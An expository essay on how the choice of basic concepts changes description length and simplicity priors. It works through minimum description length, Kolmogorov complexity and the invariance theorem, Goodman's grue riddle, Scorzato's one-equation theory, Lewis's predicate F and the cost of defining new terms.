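# How the choice of concepts decides which AI explanations look simple and persuasive

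## Description length and why it depends on a vocabulary

Scientists, statisticians and philosophers commonly hold that when two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is preferable. This rule is usually called Occam's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives versions of it from Aristotle, Newton and Einstein, and reports a survey of 25 Nobel laureates in economics in which almost all replied that simplicity played a role in their research.

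Applying the rule requires a measure of simplicity. One exact measure is length, by which the simplest explanation is the one that takes the fewest symbols to write down. But the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. Each language has a vocabulary, the concepts it treats as basic and leaves undefined, and which statements are short depends on that vocabulary. This matters wherever people take brevity as a sign of truth or understanding. They now do so in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers try to sum up the workings of very large models in a few sentences that other people can rely on.

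Which of two patterns is simpler to describe depends on the vocabulary available. Suppose one shop closes for a day each spring, on 31 March in 2024, 20 April in 2025, 5 April in 2026 and 28 March in 2027. Anyone who knows the Western church calendar can say "it closes on Easter Sunday". Someone who has only months and days must either keep a list that grows every year or spell out the rule, which is roughly the first Sunday after the first full moon on or after 21 March. A second shop closes every 5 April, which is a complete description in months and days. In a language that dates events only by their distance from Easter, the second shop looks erratic, because it closes five days after Easter in 2024, fifteen days before it in 2025, on Easter itself in 2026 and eight days after it in 2027.

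Simplicity still depends on a choice of concepts if we count things instead of words. Philosophers distinguish elegance, or how concisely a theory can be stated, from parsimony, or how many kinds of thing it says exist. The two can conflict. Astronomers kept the laws of the solar system short by postulating an additional, unseen planet, Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a count of kinds depends on how one divides the world into kinds. For instance, it is unclear whether a new arrangement of familiar particles makes a new kind of particle.

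### Codes, bits and probabilities

A code pairs each message a sender might send with a string of 0s and 1s, called bits. Sender and receiver agree on the code in advance. One bit can record the result of a coin flip, and k bits can record k flips. In general, identifying one item among n takes about log2 n bits, where log2 n is the number of times one must double 1 to reach n. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* applies this to a New York Lotto ticket. There are 12,271,512 ways to choose six numbers from 48, so 24 bits are enough to identify any ticket. Typing the same ticket as twelve digits of ordinary computer text, at eight bits a digit, takes 96 bits.

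The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it in a given code, so it depends on the code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), a paper on transformers (the type of network behind current language models), makes this dependence explicit in its notation. Each code D has its own length measure L_D, and L_D(x) is the length of the shortest string that D decodes into x.

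Most messages contain several items in a row, and a careless code can make them ambiguous. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a code for four letters in which A is 10, B is 110, C is 1 and D is 0. A receiver who gets 110 cannot tell whether the sender meant B, CA or CCD. A prefix code avoids this by requiring that no codeword be the beginning of another. For example, A could be 0, B 10, C 110 and D 111. The stream 0111010110 then splits in only one way, into ADABC, and the receiver knows each letter as soon as its last bit arrives.

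This requirement limits how short the codewords can be. Once 0 stands for A, no other codeword may start with 0, so A uses up half of all possible strings. B uses up a quarter, and C and D use up an eighth each. These shares add up to exactly 1, which leaves no room for a fifth letter. In general, a codeword of L bits takes a share of 2^-L (2 to the power of minus L), and the shares in a prefix code never add up to more than 1. This is Kraft's inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths whose shares add up to at most 1, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

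Shares that add up to at most 1 can serve as probabilities. A length of L bits becomes a probability of 2^-L, so 10 bits correspond to about one chance in a thousand and 20 bits to about one in a million, with each extra bit halving the probability. The conversion also works from probabilities to lengths. Bédard imagines a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. The matching codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits long for the first four horses and 6 bits long for each of the others. Reporting the winner then takes 2 bits on average, compared with 3 bits if all the codewords are of equal length.

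Applying the same conversion to hypotheses gives a simplicity prior, a rule that assigns shorter hypotheses more probability before any data arrive. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) presents the conversion as the formal basis for treating a measure of complexity as a prior.

No code can make every sequence short. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* shows this with a counting argument. Because there are few short strings, any fixed code can shorten at most a fraction 2^-k of all sequences of a given length by more than k bits. If someone flips a fair coin many times, the chance that such a code will shorten the record by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. A large saving is therefore good evidence of a pattern, provided that the code was chosen before anyone saw the data. After seeing the data, anybody can write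 a code that assigns the codeword 1 to the observed sequence and no codeword to any other. The description is then only one bit long, but its length is not evidence of a pattern.

### A message in two parts

Data seldom follow a hypothesis exactly, so a fair measure has to count the exceptions as well as the rule. In a two-part code, the sender first states a hypothesis H and then uses it to describe the data D. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), where the second term is the length of the data's description for a receiver who already has H. Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the hypothesis that minimizes this total. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) trace both the name and the two-part code for statistical models to Jorma Rissanen's 1978 paper.

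Suppose 100 coin flips give 90 heads. Listing the flips one by one takes 100 bits. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) gives the formula for an alternative, which is to send the number of heads first. That number is between 0 and 100, so it is one of 101 possibilities and takes log2 101, or about 7 bits. About 17 trillion sequences of 100 flips contain exactly 90 heads. If sender and receiver number these sequences in the same standard order, the sender can then identify the right one with about 44 bits. The total is about 51 bits, roughly half the length of the plain list.

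Boullé and colleagues compare this with a cruder code that also starts with the count, but then encodes the flips one at a time, with a shorter codeword for the more common side. The cruder code is slightly wasteful because it reserves codewords for sequences that the count has already ruled out.

| Way of describing 100 flips | Bits if 90 are heads | Bits if 50 are heads |
|---|---|---|
| List every flip | 100 | 100 |
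| Count of heads, then which arrangement | 51 | 103 |
| Count of heads, then flip by flip | 54 | 107 |

With 50 heads, sending the count only makes the message longer. MDL guards against reading patterns into noise because a hypothesis must save more bits than it takes to state it.

The vocabulary affects the example in two ways. First, both two-part codes have a concept of "how many heads" but not of "every tenth flip". If the ten tails fell on flips 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, a person would notice at once, but either code would use just as many bits as for ten tails scattered at random. Second, we can choose how many bits to use for each count. Suppose two conjurors use a trick coin so often that they give "90 heads" a one-bit codeword. By Kraft's inequality, the other hundred counts then need about 7.6 bits each, up from 6.7, if they are all treated equally. The conjurors describe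 the flips in 45 bits, and their code implies a prior probability of 1/2 for "90 heads", compared with 1/101 under the code that treats all counts equally.

Grünwald locates the problem in the first term, L(H), the length of the hypothesis. If H gives the data a probability P, the only reasonable choice for the second term is -log2 P. No comparable rule fixes L(H), since the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and Grünwald accepts that the procedure is then "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Having plenty of data reduces this danger. For a wide range of models, any code for hypotheses will eventually lead to the true source, if the source is among the candidates and the code stays the same as the sample grows. But this can take a lot of data, and with small samples different codes favour different hypotheses.

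Rissanen's later work, which Grünwald calls refined MDL, does not describe H separately. It assigns one code to a whole set of hypotheses and adds a penalty that grows with the variety of data the set could have fitted. Grünwald's example comes from research on perception, where two formulas relate the physical intensity of a light to how bright it looks. Stevens' formula is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b). Each has two adjustable numbers, so they are equally complex by a simple count of parameters. Yet when researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula and fitted both, Stevens' fitted better in 67% of the trials. Stevens' formula can fit a wider variety of data, so refined MDL gives it a larger penalty, however the formula is written.

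Grünwald takes this to answer the objection that MDL is arbitrary, but it answers only part of it. Refined MDL settles how to code the data once the sets of hypotheses to compare have been listed, but a person still has to choose those sets. Rissanen himself regarded such sets only as languages for describing useful properties of data. The user often has a smaller choice to make as well. Grünwald and Roos note that for most popular models whose outcomes have no upper limit, the complexity penalty is infinite unless the user restricts the parameters or supplies a weighting over them.

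### The shortest program

A more ambitious approach is to measure length in a language that can express any pattern a computer can produce. A universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, provides such a language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that makes a specified universal machine print the data and stop. Grünwald illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line loop can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times. If the sequence came from a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly contains the whole sequence and prints it. A short program can generate as many digits of pi as one likes, even though they look as patternless as the coin flips.

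With this measure, a description can use "every tenth flip" or any other computable regularity. It has two drawbacks. The first is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of arbitrary data, so in practice people use narrower codes like those for the coin. The second is that somebody must still choose the machine. *Meaningful Information* fixes one reference machine "once and for all". A different machine would give different lengths, but for any two machines the difference is at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. This result is called the invariance theorem.

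The best-known simplicity prior is based on Kolmogorov complexity. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present it as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations with Ockham's advice to keep only the simplest. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, keeps every consistent theory but gives shorter ones more weight. A hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits starts with a weight of 2^-K, and evidence then raises or lowers that weight by the ordinary rules of probability. Rathmanner and Hutter even say one can argue that the problem of optimal inductive inference "is solved".

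### Short, probable, easy

A person who calls an explanation simple may mean that it is short to state, that it was probable before the evidence came in, or that it is easy to grasp. The first two are easy to confuse because the formula 2^-L converts a description's length, L, into a number that can be used as a probability. Being able to convert lengths this way is not a reason to believe the resulting probabilities.

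Grünwald treats MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, not as a belief that simpler models are likelier to be true. He also holds that using a code does not mean assuming that the world produces data with frequencies that match the code. Suppose a quantity follows an exponential curve, which no polynomial equals, and an analyst uses MDL to choose among polynomials. The analyst will start with a low-degree polynomial and move to higher degrees as data accumulate, getting ever closer to the curve even though every polynomial chosen is false.

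The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds the contrary view that it is an "ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The philosopher Elliott Sober denies that there is any general answer, and argues that an appeal to parsimony is only as good as the subject's background assumptions. Dependence on vocabulary is a much bigger problem for Swinburne's position than for Grünwald's, at least if simplicity means shortness. Grünwald treats preferring simplicity as a strategy, and two different strategies can both be good. But if shortness is evidence of truth, and two languages rank the same pair of hypotheses in opposite orders, at least one of the languages is misleading, and Swinburne needs a way to tell which.

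A hypothesis can also be probable without having a short program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a machine that runs random code, and measures a hypothesis's probability by how likely the code is to express it. A short program raises that probability, but so do many long ones. For example, a hypothesis expressed by 1,024 different 30-bit programs is as probable as one expressed by a single 20-bit program.

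Psychologists can measure how easily people grasp something. Some of the best evidence linking this to description length comes from *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021), which reports five experiments with sequences of two tones or two visual symbols. Participants learned a sequence by repetition and then tried to catch occasional wrong items. The paper proposes a small mental language with instructions for staying on the same item, switching to the other and repeating, where a repetition may contain other repetitions. It scores each sequence by the length of its shortest formula in that language. By this score, AAABBBAAABBB is no more complex than AAABBB, though it is twice as long. The scores predicted how complex people judged the sequences to be and how well they caught the errors, better than six rival measures did. Two-tone sequences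 are very different from scientific explanations, but the result does tie ease to description length in one particular vocabulary.

That vocabulary need not be the same for everyone. *The language of geometry* describes a related study that used sequences of positions in space. Shortest descriptions in the proposed language predicted the errors of educated adults very well. For young children and for members of the Munduruku, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, a language with fewer instructions gave similar results. Researchers also have to choose the instructions before they can measure description length. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, a later study in this line, states that defining such a language "requires the selection of a vocabulary of primitives".

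A change of vocabulary changes shortness by definition. It also changes any probability computed from shortness, but not necessarily one that rests on something else, such as a record of how many coins in circulation are trick coins. Ease changes as people learn new terms, but probably less freely than a code does, since nobody can rewrite a memory the way the conjurors rewrote their codebook. The freedom a code allows is clearest with invented words such as "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's colour term, which lets a bizarre prediction about emeralds take no more words than a sensible one.

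## How new terms can make any hypothesis short

Goodman set out the example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and called the problem behind it the new riddle of induction. The old riddle is David Hume's argument of 1739 that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman did not dispute Hume's argument, but raised a different problem. Any set of observations fits a great many patterns. We readily extend a few of them to new cases and would never extend the rest, and Goodman asked what separates the two groups. Luigi Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, finds this much more disturbing than Hume's puzzle because it concerns our inability to explain our own assumptions.

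### Emeralds in two languages

An object is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. An object is bleen if it is blue and first examined before that date, or if it is green and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two laws differ about an emerald first examined in 2031, which should be green under the first law and blue under the second.

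The grue law can be true without any stone changing colour, because the emeralds first found from 2030 on would have been blue all along. The riddle is the same under a variant that the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors uses, in which grue things are green before the date and blue after it. Scorzato distinguishes the two definitions in a 2025 draft of the same paper.

Suppose a language has 16 symbols, each with a 4-bit codeword. The green law is ALL EMERALD GREEN, which is 3 symbols or 12 bits. The grue law is ALL EMERALD IF FIRST-SEEN BEFORE 2030 THEN GREEN ELSE BLUE, which is 10 symbols or 40 bits. Under a simplicity prior, the 28-bit gap favours the green law by 2^28 to one, or about 268 million to one.

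If we replace GREEN and BLUE with GRUE and BLEEN and keep the other 14 symbols, the grue law becomes ALL EMERALD GRUE, at 12 bits. The green law becomes ALL EMERALD IF FIRST-SEEN BEFORE 2030 THEN GRUE ELSE BLEEN, at 40 bits. The odds now favour the grue law by as much as they favoured the green law before. In a language with all four colour words, which has 18 symbols at about 4.2 bits each, the two laws are equally short.

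| Basic colour words | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, blue | 12 bits | 40 bits | 268 million to 1 for green |
| Grue, bleen | 40 bits | 12 bits | 268 million to 1 for grue |
| All four | 12.5 bits | 12.5 bits | Even |

Examining a million more emeralds before 2030 would not help us decide between the two laws. By the ordinary rules of probability, the odds after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two laws gave to what happened. Both laws make it certain that an emerald examined in 2026 will be green, so the ratio is 1 and the odds remain those set by the choice of vocabulary. By contrast, a single new emerald examined in 2030 would refute one of the laws. As we saw, almost any code for hypotheses leads to the truth with enough data, but here the inventor of the rival law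 chooses when the useful data begin.

Once that date passes, the inventor can choose a later one. Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, retold the example with the date set at 1 January 2020. Miners have found green emeralds since then, so that grue law is false, but these finds don't contradict the grue laws for 2030, 2040 or any later year. Given a symbol for "green if first examined before 2030, otherwise red", the prediction that later emeralds will be red also takes 12 bits, and the same is true for any other colour.

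Goodman argues that whether a colour's definition mentions a date depends on which terms one starts with. Most people first object that grue is a fake colour because its definition mentions a date and the definition of green does not. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green: a thing is green if it is grue and first examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before then. To them, green would be the contrived term. There may still be good reasons to prefer green, such as that we can see something is green without looking at a clock, but anyone who gives that reason is no longer relying on length.

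The new word shortens the law by 28 bits because it replaces the first language's eight-symbol phrase, IF FIRST-SEEN BEFORE 2030 THEN GREEN ELSE BLUE, with one symbol. The other seven symbols have moved to the dictionary, which a count of the symbols in the law does not include.

### One equation for everything

The word "grue" shortens one law. The same move can shorten a whole science. Scorzato starts from a remark of Einstein's, that science aims to derive the greatest number of facts "from the smallest number of hypotheses", and asks how anyone is supposed to count hypotheses. Take two laws of physics: F = ma, which relates force to mass and acceleration, and P = cT, which relates the pressure of a gas at fixed volume to its temperature. Ignoring units, we can combine them by moving everything to one side, squaring and adding:

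Ξ = (F − ma)² + (P − cT)²

A square is never negative, so Ξ (the Greek letter xi) is zero only when both brackets are zero. The equation "Ξ = 0" is therefore true exactly when both laws are true. Each further law adds another square inside Ξ, but the theory is still written "Ξ = 0". Laws that are not equations can be included too. For each one, Scorzato defines a quantity that is 0 if the statement is true and nonzero if it is false. "All emeralds are grue" can be included just as easily. Scorzato credits several earlier writers with noticing the trick, the earliest being Feynman, Leighton and Sands in their 1963 physics lectures.

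Scorzato's 2012 paper uses a single letter, Ξ, to write an entire theory as "Ξ = 0". The equation is short because the theory's complexity has moved into the meaning of Ξ, and nobody could calculate anything from it without first unpacking that meaning. Scorzato accepts that no interesting result can be deduced from the letter alone, and that everything the theory implies would have to come from how people interpret it.

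Physicists do a mild version of this all the time. *The Rubber band and the Ruler* (2016) gives the example of the wave equation □Ψ = −m²Ψ, which physicists find as simple as any other but an outsider might read aloud as "square fork = - m two fork". The box alone abbreviates a combination of second derivatives in time and three directions of space. The equation looks simple to students after they have spent years learning what the symbols mean.

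New terms can also make any theory look simple when we count something other than symbols. Scorzato points out that if we count kinds of thing, we can define one new kind as the union of all the old ones, and the theory then has a single kind. Other philosophers count ad hoc assumptions against a theory, meaning those added only to save it from conflicting data. But if the whole theory is written as "Ξ = 0", it has only one assumption, and we cannot separate the ad hoc parts from the rest.

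If each theory can be written in whatever language makes it shortest, all theories come out equally short, so length cannot be used to choose between them. Requiring a single language for all theories allows comparison by length, but whoever picks the language can pick one that makes their preferred theory the shortest. Grue is an example of this second problem.

### Lewis's predicate F

The philosopher David Lewis ran into the same difficulty while trying to say what a law of nature is. Some regularities are only accidents. Even if every coin in a certain fountain is copper, nobody would call that a law. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proposes comparing all the true systems of statements about the world to find the one that best balances simplicity and informativeness. A balance is needed because adding facts makes a system more informative but less simple. The laws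 are the regularities in the best system, which would not include the one about the coins.

Lewis then shows why this proposal fails. Take any system S, however long. Let F be a predicate that applies to everything in each possible world where S is true, and to nothing in any other world. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Whether a teacup is F depends only on which world it belongs to, not on its shape or material. If S is true in our world, the teacup, the Moon and everything else are F; otherwise, nothing is. So the sentence "everything is F" is true in exactly the worlds where S is true. If the language treats F as basic, that sentence is the only axiom S needs.

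Adding facts to a system then no longer makes it less simple, because a different F can express a longer S just as briefly. On Lewis's account, the best system is therefore the most informative one, which includes every truth. Every regularity follows from that system, including the one about the coins. Every regularity would then count as a law, which Lewis says "must be wrong."

F is a purer case than Ξ. A physicist with enough time could write out what Ξ abbreviates, but F is basic, so the language contains no definition of it to write out. Its one axiom can express a complete history of the universe as easily as it can express Newton's laws. In Lewis's account, simplicity is supposed to keep the clutter out, but it no longer does so once F is available.

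### The same data on two dials

Scientists often fit curves to data, and relabelling an axis can change which curve looks simple, just as "grue" changes which hypothesis about emeralds looks simple. Often the relabelling is harmless. A dropped stone falls about 5 metres in one second, 20 metres in two and 45 metres in three. These distances lie on a parabola when plotted against time, and on a straight line when plotted against the square of the time. Extending either plot gives the same distance for four seconds, so it hardly matters which we use.

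Problems arise when people let the look of a plot decide what to predict. Suppose a laboratory measures a lamp's brightness at dial settings 0, 1 and 2 and gets readings of 0, 1 and 2. The obvious curve is the straight line brightness = x, where x is the setting, which predicts a reading of 3 at setting 3. But the curve brightness = (x − 1)³ + 1 also passes through all three points, and it predicts 9. Statisticians would call the straight line simpler.

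A second laboratory has the same lamp but numbers its dial differently. Where the first dial reads x, the second reads w = (x − 1)³ + 1. This scale is usable because every position has exactly one number and the numbers rise as the dial turns. At the three positions tried so far, w is 0, 1 and 2, so the two laboratories' notebooks are identical. The second laboratory also draws a straight line, brightness = w. But the next position, marked 3 on the first dial, is marked 9 on the second, so the second laboratory expects a reading of 9. Its staff would find the first laboratory's line strange, because on their dial it is 1 plus the cube root of (w − 1), which is not a polynomial.

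Both laboratories have the same data and draw the straightest line through it, yet one predicts 3 and the other predicts 9. The numbers painted on the second dial now contain the complexity of the cubic. The philosopher Graham Priest connected curve fitting with grue in a 1976 paper, *Gruesome Simplicity*. Scorzato cites Elliott Sober for the point that a high-degree polynomial stops looking complex after a suitable change of variables.

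The philosopher Karl Popper measured simplicity by counting adjustable numbers, or parameters, but that does not help here. A straight line has two parameters and a general cubic has four, and the first laboratory needs a cubic to describe the curve that the second describes with a line. Scorzato notes that the count is well defined only when the theories being compared belong to one fixed class and are written with the same parameters. Even for a single set of curves, the count can be changed by combining parameters. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536, a single number that stores both.

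Interleaving two parameters into one does not affect refined MDL, because the set still contains the same curves. But refined MDL can't be used to choose between the laboratories. Straight lines in x and straight lines in w differ only at positions where nobody has taken a reading. At the three positions tried so far, they give exactly the same predictions, so the two sets fit equally well and receive equal penalties.

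### A machine that prints x for one bit

Kolmogorov complexity, with its universal machine, looks harder to cheat. Cheating turns out to take one extra instruction. Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let x be a particular string, say the record of a million coin flips. On U, the shortest program for x is almost certainly about a million bits long. Now build a machine V that works as follows:

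- If the input is 0, V prints x and stops.
- If the input is 1 followed by a program p, V runs p exactly as U would.

On V, the complexity of x is 1 bit. The complexity of every other string is one bit higher than on U, because its program now needs a 1 in front. In symbols, K_V(x) = 1, and K_V(y) = K_U(y) + 1 for every y other than x.

The one-bit code written after seeing the data is easy to dismiss because it cannot describe anything else. V is harder to dismiss because it can still run every program that U can. That makes it a universal machine by the usual definition, so requiring a universal machine does not rule it out.

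The invariance theorem does not rule this out either. It allows description lengths on two machines to differ by up to a fixed number of bits, called the translation constant. This constant is 1 going from U to V but about a million going from V to U, because a program that makes U imitate V must encode x. The theorem holds for U and V, but it allows a difference as large as the whole complexity of x, which is now built into V.

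Under a simplicity prior, x starts with a weight of 1/2 on V, compared with about one in 2^1,000,000 on U. Every other string loses half its weight, so the odds among the others do not change. The builder could also reserve the input 0 for a program that predicts emerald colours by the grue law, and that law would then start with half the total weight.

To a user of U, V is obviously rigged. The comparison with grue is imperfect here, because green and grue are equally easy to define in terms of each other. A user of V can describe U in a few words (put a 1 before every input), whereas a user of U needs a million bits to describe V. So V has something built into it that U lacks, though U may in turn have things built into it that some third machine lacks.

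Scorzato cites Kelly, and also Delahaye and Zenil, for versions of this argument, and concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is well suited to studying what happens as data accumulate while the language stays fixed. But we cannot use it to determine which of several theories is simplest for a fixed body of data if each theory is stated in the language that suits it best.

### What renaming leaves alone

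Giving a hypothesis a shorter name does not change how well it fits the data. In a two-part code, L(H) + L(D|H), renaming can change only L(H), the length of the hypothesis.

Counting the bits needed to encode the data limits how much a new term can help a hypothesis. Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds and found them all green. The coin-flip hypothesis, that each emerald is green or blue with equal chance, gives this record a probability of 2^-1,000, so encoding the data takes 1,000 bits. Even in a language that gives the hypothesis a one-bit name, the total is 1,001 bits. The green law makes the record certain, so the data need no extra bits, and its total is 40 bits even in the grue language. The coin-flip total is 961 bits higher, even with a vocabulary designed to favor that hypothesis. "All emeralds are red" does worse still, because it gives the record a probability of zero.

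Renaming is most dangerous when a hypothesis already fits the data well. The extreme case is a hypothesis that just repeats the data, which fits perfectly. Minimum description length (MDL) usually prevents this kind of overfitting by penalizing long hypotheses, but giving the hypothesis a one-bit name removes that penalty.

Requiring people to fix their vocabulary before they see the data prevents that abuse, because a fixed code can shorten only a few sequences. V gives x a one-bit program, but it can do the same for at most one other string, and then it has no inputs left for the rest. So any hypothesis can be made short, but not all of them at once. Fixing the vocabulary early doesn't solve the grue problem, though. People who had spoken of grue and bleen long before they saw an emerald would still find the grue law shorter.

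People disagree about how much this undermines simplicity. Scorzato sees no problem in length depending on language, since an awkward language ought to produce awkward statements. The threat is that every theory might become trivially short in some language, but Scorzato argues that realistic theories escape this because nobody could measure quantities like Ξ. Lewis rules out F by requiring that the basic terms name perfectly natural properties. Both replies have to appeal to something other than length, because which theories are short depends on the language. A more mundane reply is to count a new term's definition towards the length of any hypothesis that uses it, since a listener who has never heard of grue needs its eight-symbol definition to use the three-symbol law.

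## What it costs to introduce new terms

The number of bits it takes to define a new term for a listener who lacks it is the term's definition cost.

### Paying for "grue"

In the language with GREEN and BLUE, the two laws about emeralds use ten of the 16 four-bit symbols. Suppose the other six are DEFINE, LIME, FROG, GRASS, 2040 and a blank name that a speaker can attach to any phrase. To introduce "grue", the speaker sends DEFINE, the blank name and the phrase IF FIRST-SEEN BEFORE 2030 THEN GREEN ELSE BLUE. This definition takes ten symbols, or 40 bits. Each later use of the name replaces eight symbols with one and saves 28 bits.

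Defining "grue" makes the message longer if the speaker has only one law to state. The definition takes 40 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes another 12, for a total of 52, while spelling the law out takes 40. Even spelled out, the grue law is still 28 bits longer than the green law. With a second use of the term, the total is 64 bits, compared with 80 for spelling out both laws. In general, n uses save 28n − 40 bits, so the definition shortens the message from the second use onward.

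Ξ and Lewis's F also fail to make a message shorter once their definitions are counted. A speaker has to state every law in the theory to define Ξ, and has to state the whole system S to explain F. The physicists' box symbol easily makes up for the length of its definition, because they define it once and then use it in many equations.

Counting the length of definitions gives weaker protection against someone who uses an odd term everywhere. Suppose a speaker believes that emeralds, limes, frogs and grass are all grue. The four grue laws take 88 bits, including the definition of "grue", and the four green laws take 48. The grue system is only 40 bits longer, whereas it would be 112 bits longer if the speaker had to spell out the meaning of "grue" in each law. Once the term is defined, each further grue law adds no more bits than a green one.

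### The invariance theorem

An interpreter, which is a program that lets one machine run another machine's programs, does for a whole language what a definition does for a word. The invariance theorem follows from this, and Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves it in a few lines. Take any two universal machines, A and B. Because A can imitate any machine, there is a string d that turns A into B: when A reads d followed by a program p, it prints whatever B would print for p. The proof then has three steps:

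1. Let p be B's shortest program for some data s. Its length is K_B(s).
2. Give A the string d followed by p. A imitates B running p, and so prints s.
3. This program for A has K_B(s) bits plus the length of d. A's shortest program for s cannot be longer than that, so K_A(s) ≤ K_B(s) + |d|.

Swapping the machines gives K_B(s) ≤ K_A(s) + |e|, where e is an interpreter for A that runs on B. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. This limit, called the translation constant, is the same for all data because neither interpreter depends on s.

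A fixed number of bits hardly matters when the data is long enough. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines complexity using the programming language LISP and adds that, by the invariance theorem, "it does not really matter which one we pick".

The choice of machine can matter a great deal for short data, because the theorem puts no limit on how long the interpreters are. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects views on the size of the constant. Andrei Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but he expected reasonable choices to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes. The paper also gives a rougher guide from the days of small computers, when an interpreter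 for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Green law's lead over the grue law | 28 |
| Definition of "grue" | 40 |
| John Tromp's universal program in a very spare language | 425 |
| Kolmogorov's expected difference between reasonable machines | Hundreds |
| Interpreter for a language like Pascal | 10,000 to 100,000 |
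| Program that makes U imitate the rigged machine V | About 1,000,000 |

The theorem can't be used to choose between the two emerald laws if the constant is even a few hundred bits. Leonid Levin, who proposed a specific machine in the 1970s, noted that complexity often appears in an exponent, so an acceptable constant would be only tens of bits.

Bauwens and colleagues apply this to statistics, where an unusually short description of a record of coin flips is evidence that the coin is unfair. A description 30 bits shorter than expected would be one-in-a-billion evidence, but switching to a machine that added 30 bits to the description would cancel it. They see no practical hope of basing a formal standard of statistical proof for the courts on any specific measure of description length.

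### Nine emeralds

Data can overcome the handicap of a bad vocabulary. For speakers of the grue language, the green law starts 28 bits behind the grue law. Suppose that people misread an emerald's colour 10% of the time, so a single reading cannot refute either law, and that someone reads a new emerald as green in 2030. The green law gave that reading a probability of 0.9, and the grue law gave it 0.1. Encoding the reading therefore takes 0.15 bits with the green law and 3.32 bits with the grue law, which reduces the green law's deficit by log2 9, or 3.17 bits.

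Eight such readings add up to 25.4 bits, which leaves the grue law ahead by about 6 to 1. A ninth raises the total to 28.5 bits and puts the green law ahead by 1.4 to 1, and a tenth increases its lead to 13 to 1. Each blue reading subtracts 3.17 bits, so the green law needs green readings to outnumber blue ones by nine. If the green law is true, this takes about 11 emeralds on average. If people misread 40% of emeralds, each green reading adds only 0.58 bits, and the green law needs a surplus of 48 green readings.

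Emeralds examined before 2030 still contribute nothing, so someone who has to choose between the laws in 2029 gets no help from this calculation.

Larger handicaps take more data to overcome, but not an impossible amount. A translation constant of 10,000 bits corresponds to prior odds of 2^10,000 to one, a number with more than 3,000 digits, yet about 3,155 green readings would overturn those odds.

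The inventor of grue can respond by moving the date to 2040, but this works less well if everyone has to keep the same vocabulary. In the language whose basic words are GRUE and BLEEN, with their 2030 meanings, the new law is ALL EMERALD IF FIRST-SEEN BEFORE 2030 THEN GRUE ELSE IF FIRST-SEEN BEFORE 2040 THEN BLEEN ELSE GRUE. That takes 17 symbols, or 68 bits, while the green law takes 40 bits. So once the emeralds of the 2030s have refuted the first grue law, the green law is 28 bits shorter than the new grue law, even in a language designed against it. To regain the lead, the inventor needs another new vocabulary, and the bits needed to introduce it also count.

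### Grue as a small-n effect

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that a bad vocabulary matters less as learning problems grow, and he therefore calls grue a "small-n effect". Suppose each object under study takes n bits to describe, and a language must be able to state any hypothesis in some class about those objects. Picking out one of N hypotheses takes at least log2 N bits in the worst case, whatever the vocabulary. A language without "green" might need ten times as many bits as a better one if its speakers had to spell out the definition every time. If they can define the word once and refer back to it, they need only a fixed number of extra bits. Either way, the vocabulary has almost no effect on whether the length grows polynomially with n (like n² or n³) or exponentially (like 2^n).

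Aaronson compares grue to a programming language that has no multiplication but has the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would switch languages, or define multiplication in terms of F and then forget about F. The definition takes only one line, xy = (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y) / 2.

Languages that differ in what they can express are an exception. People who didn't know differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only by looking up solutions in an enormous table. To them it would look as clumsy as Ptolemy's astronomy, with its circles upon circles. Aaronson attributes this to a real gap in their mathematics that choosing different names would not fix.

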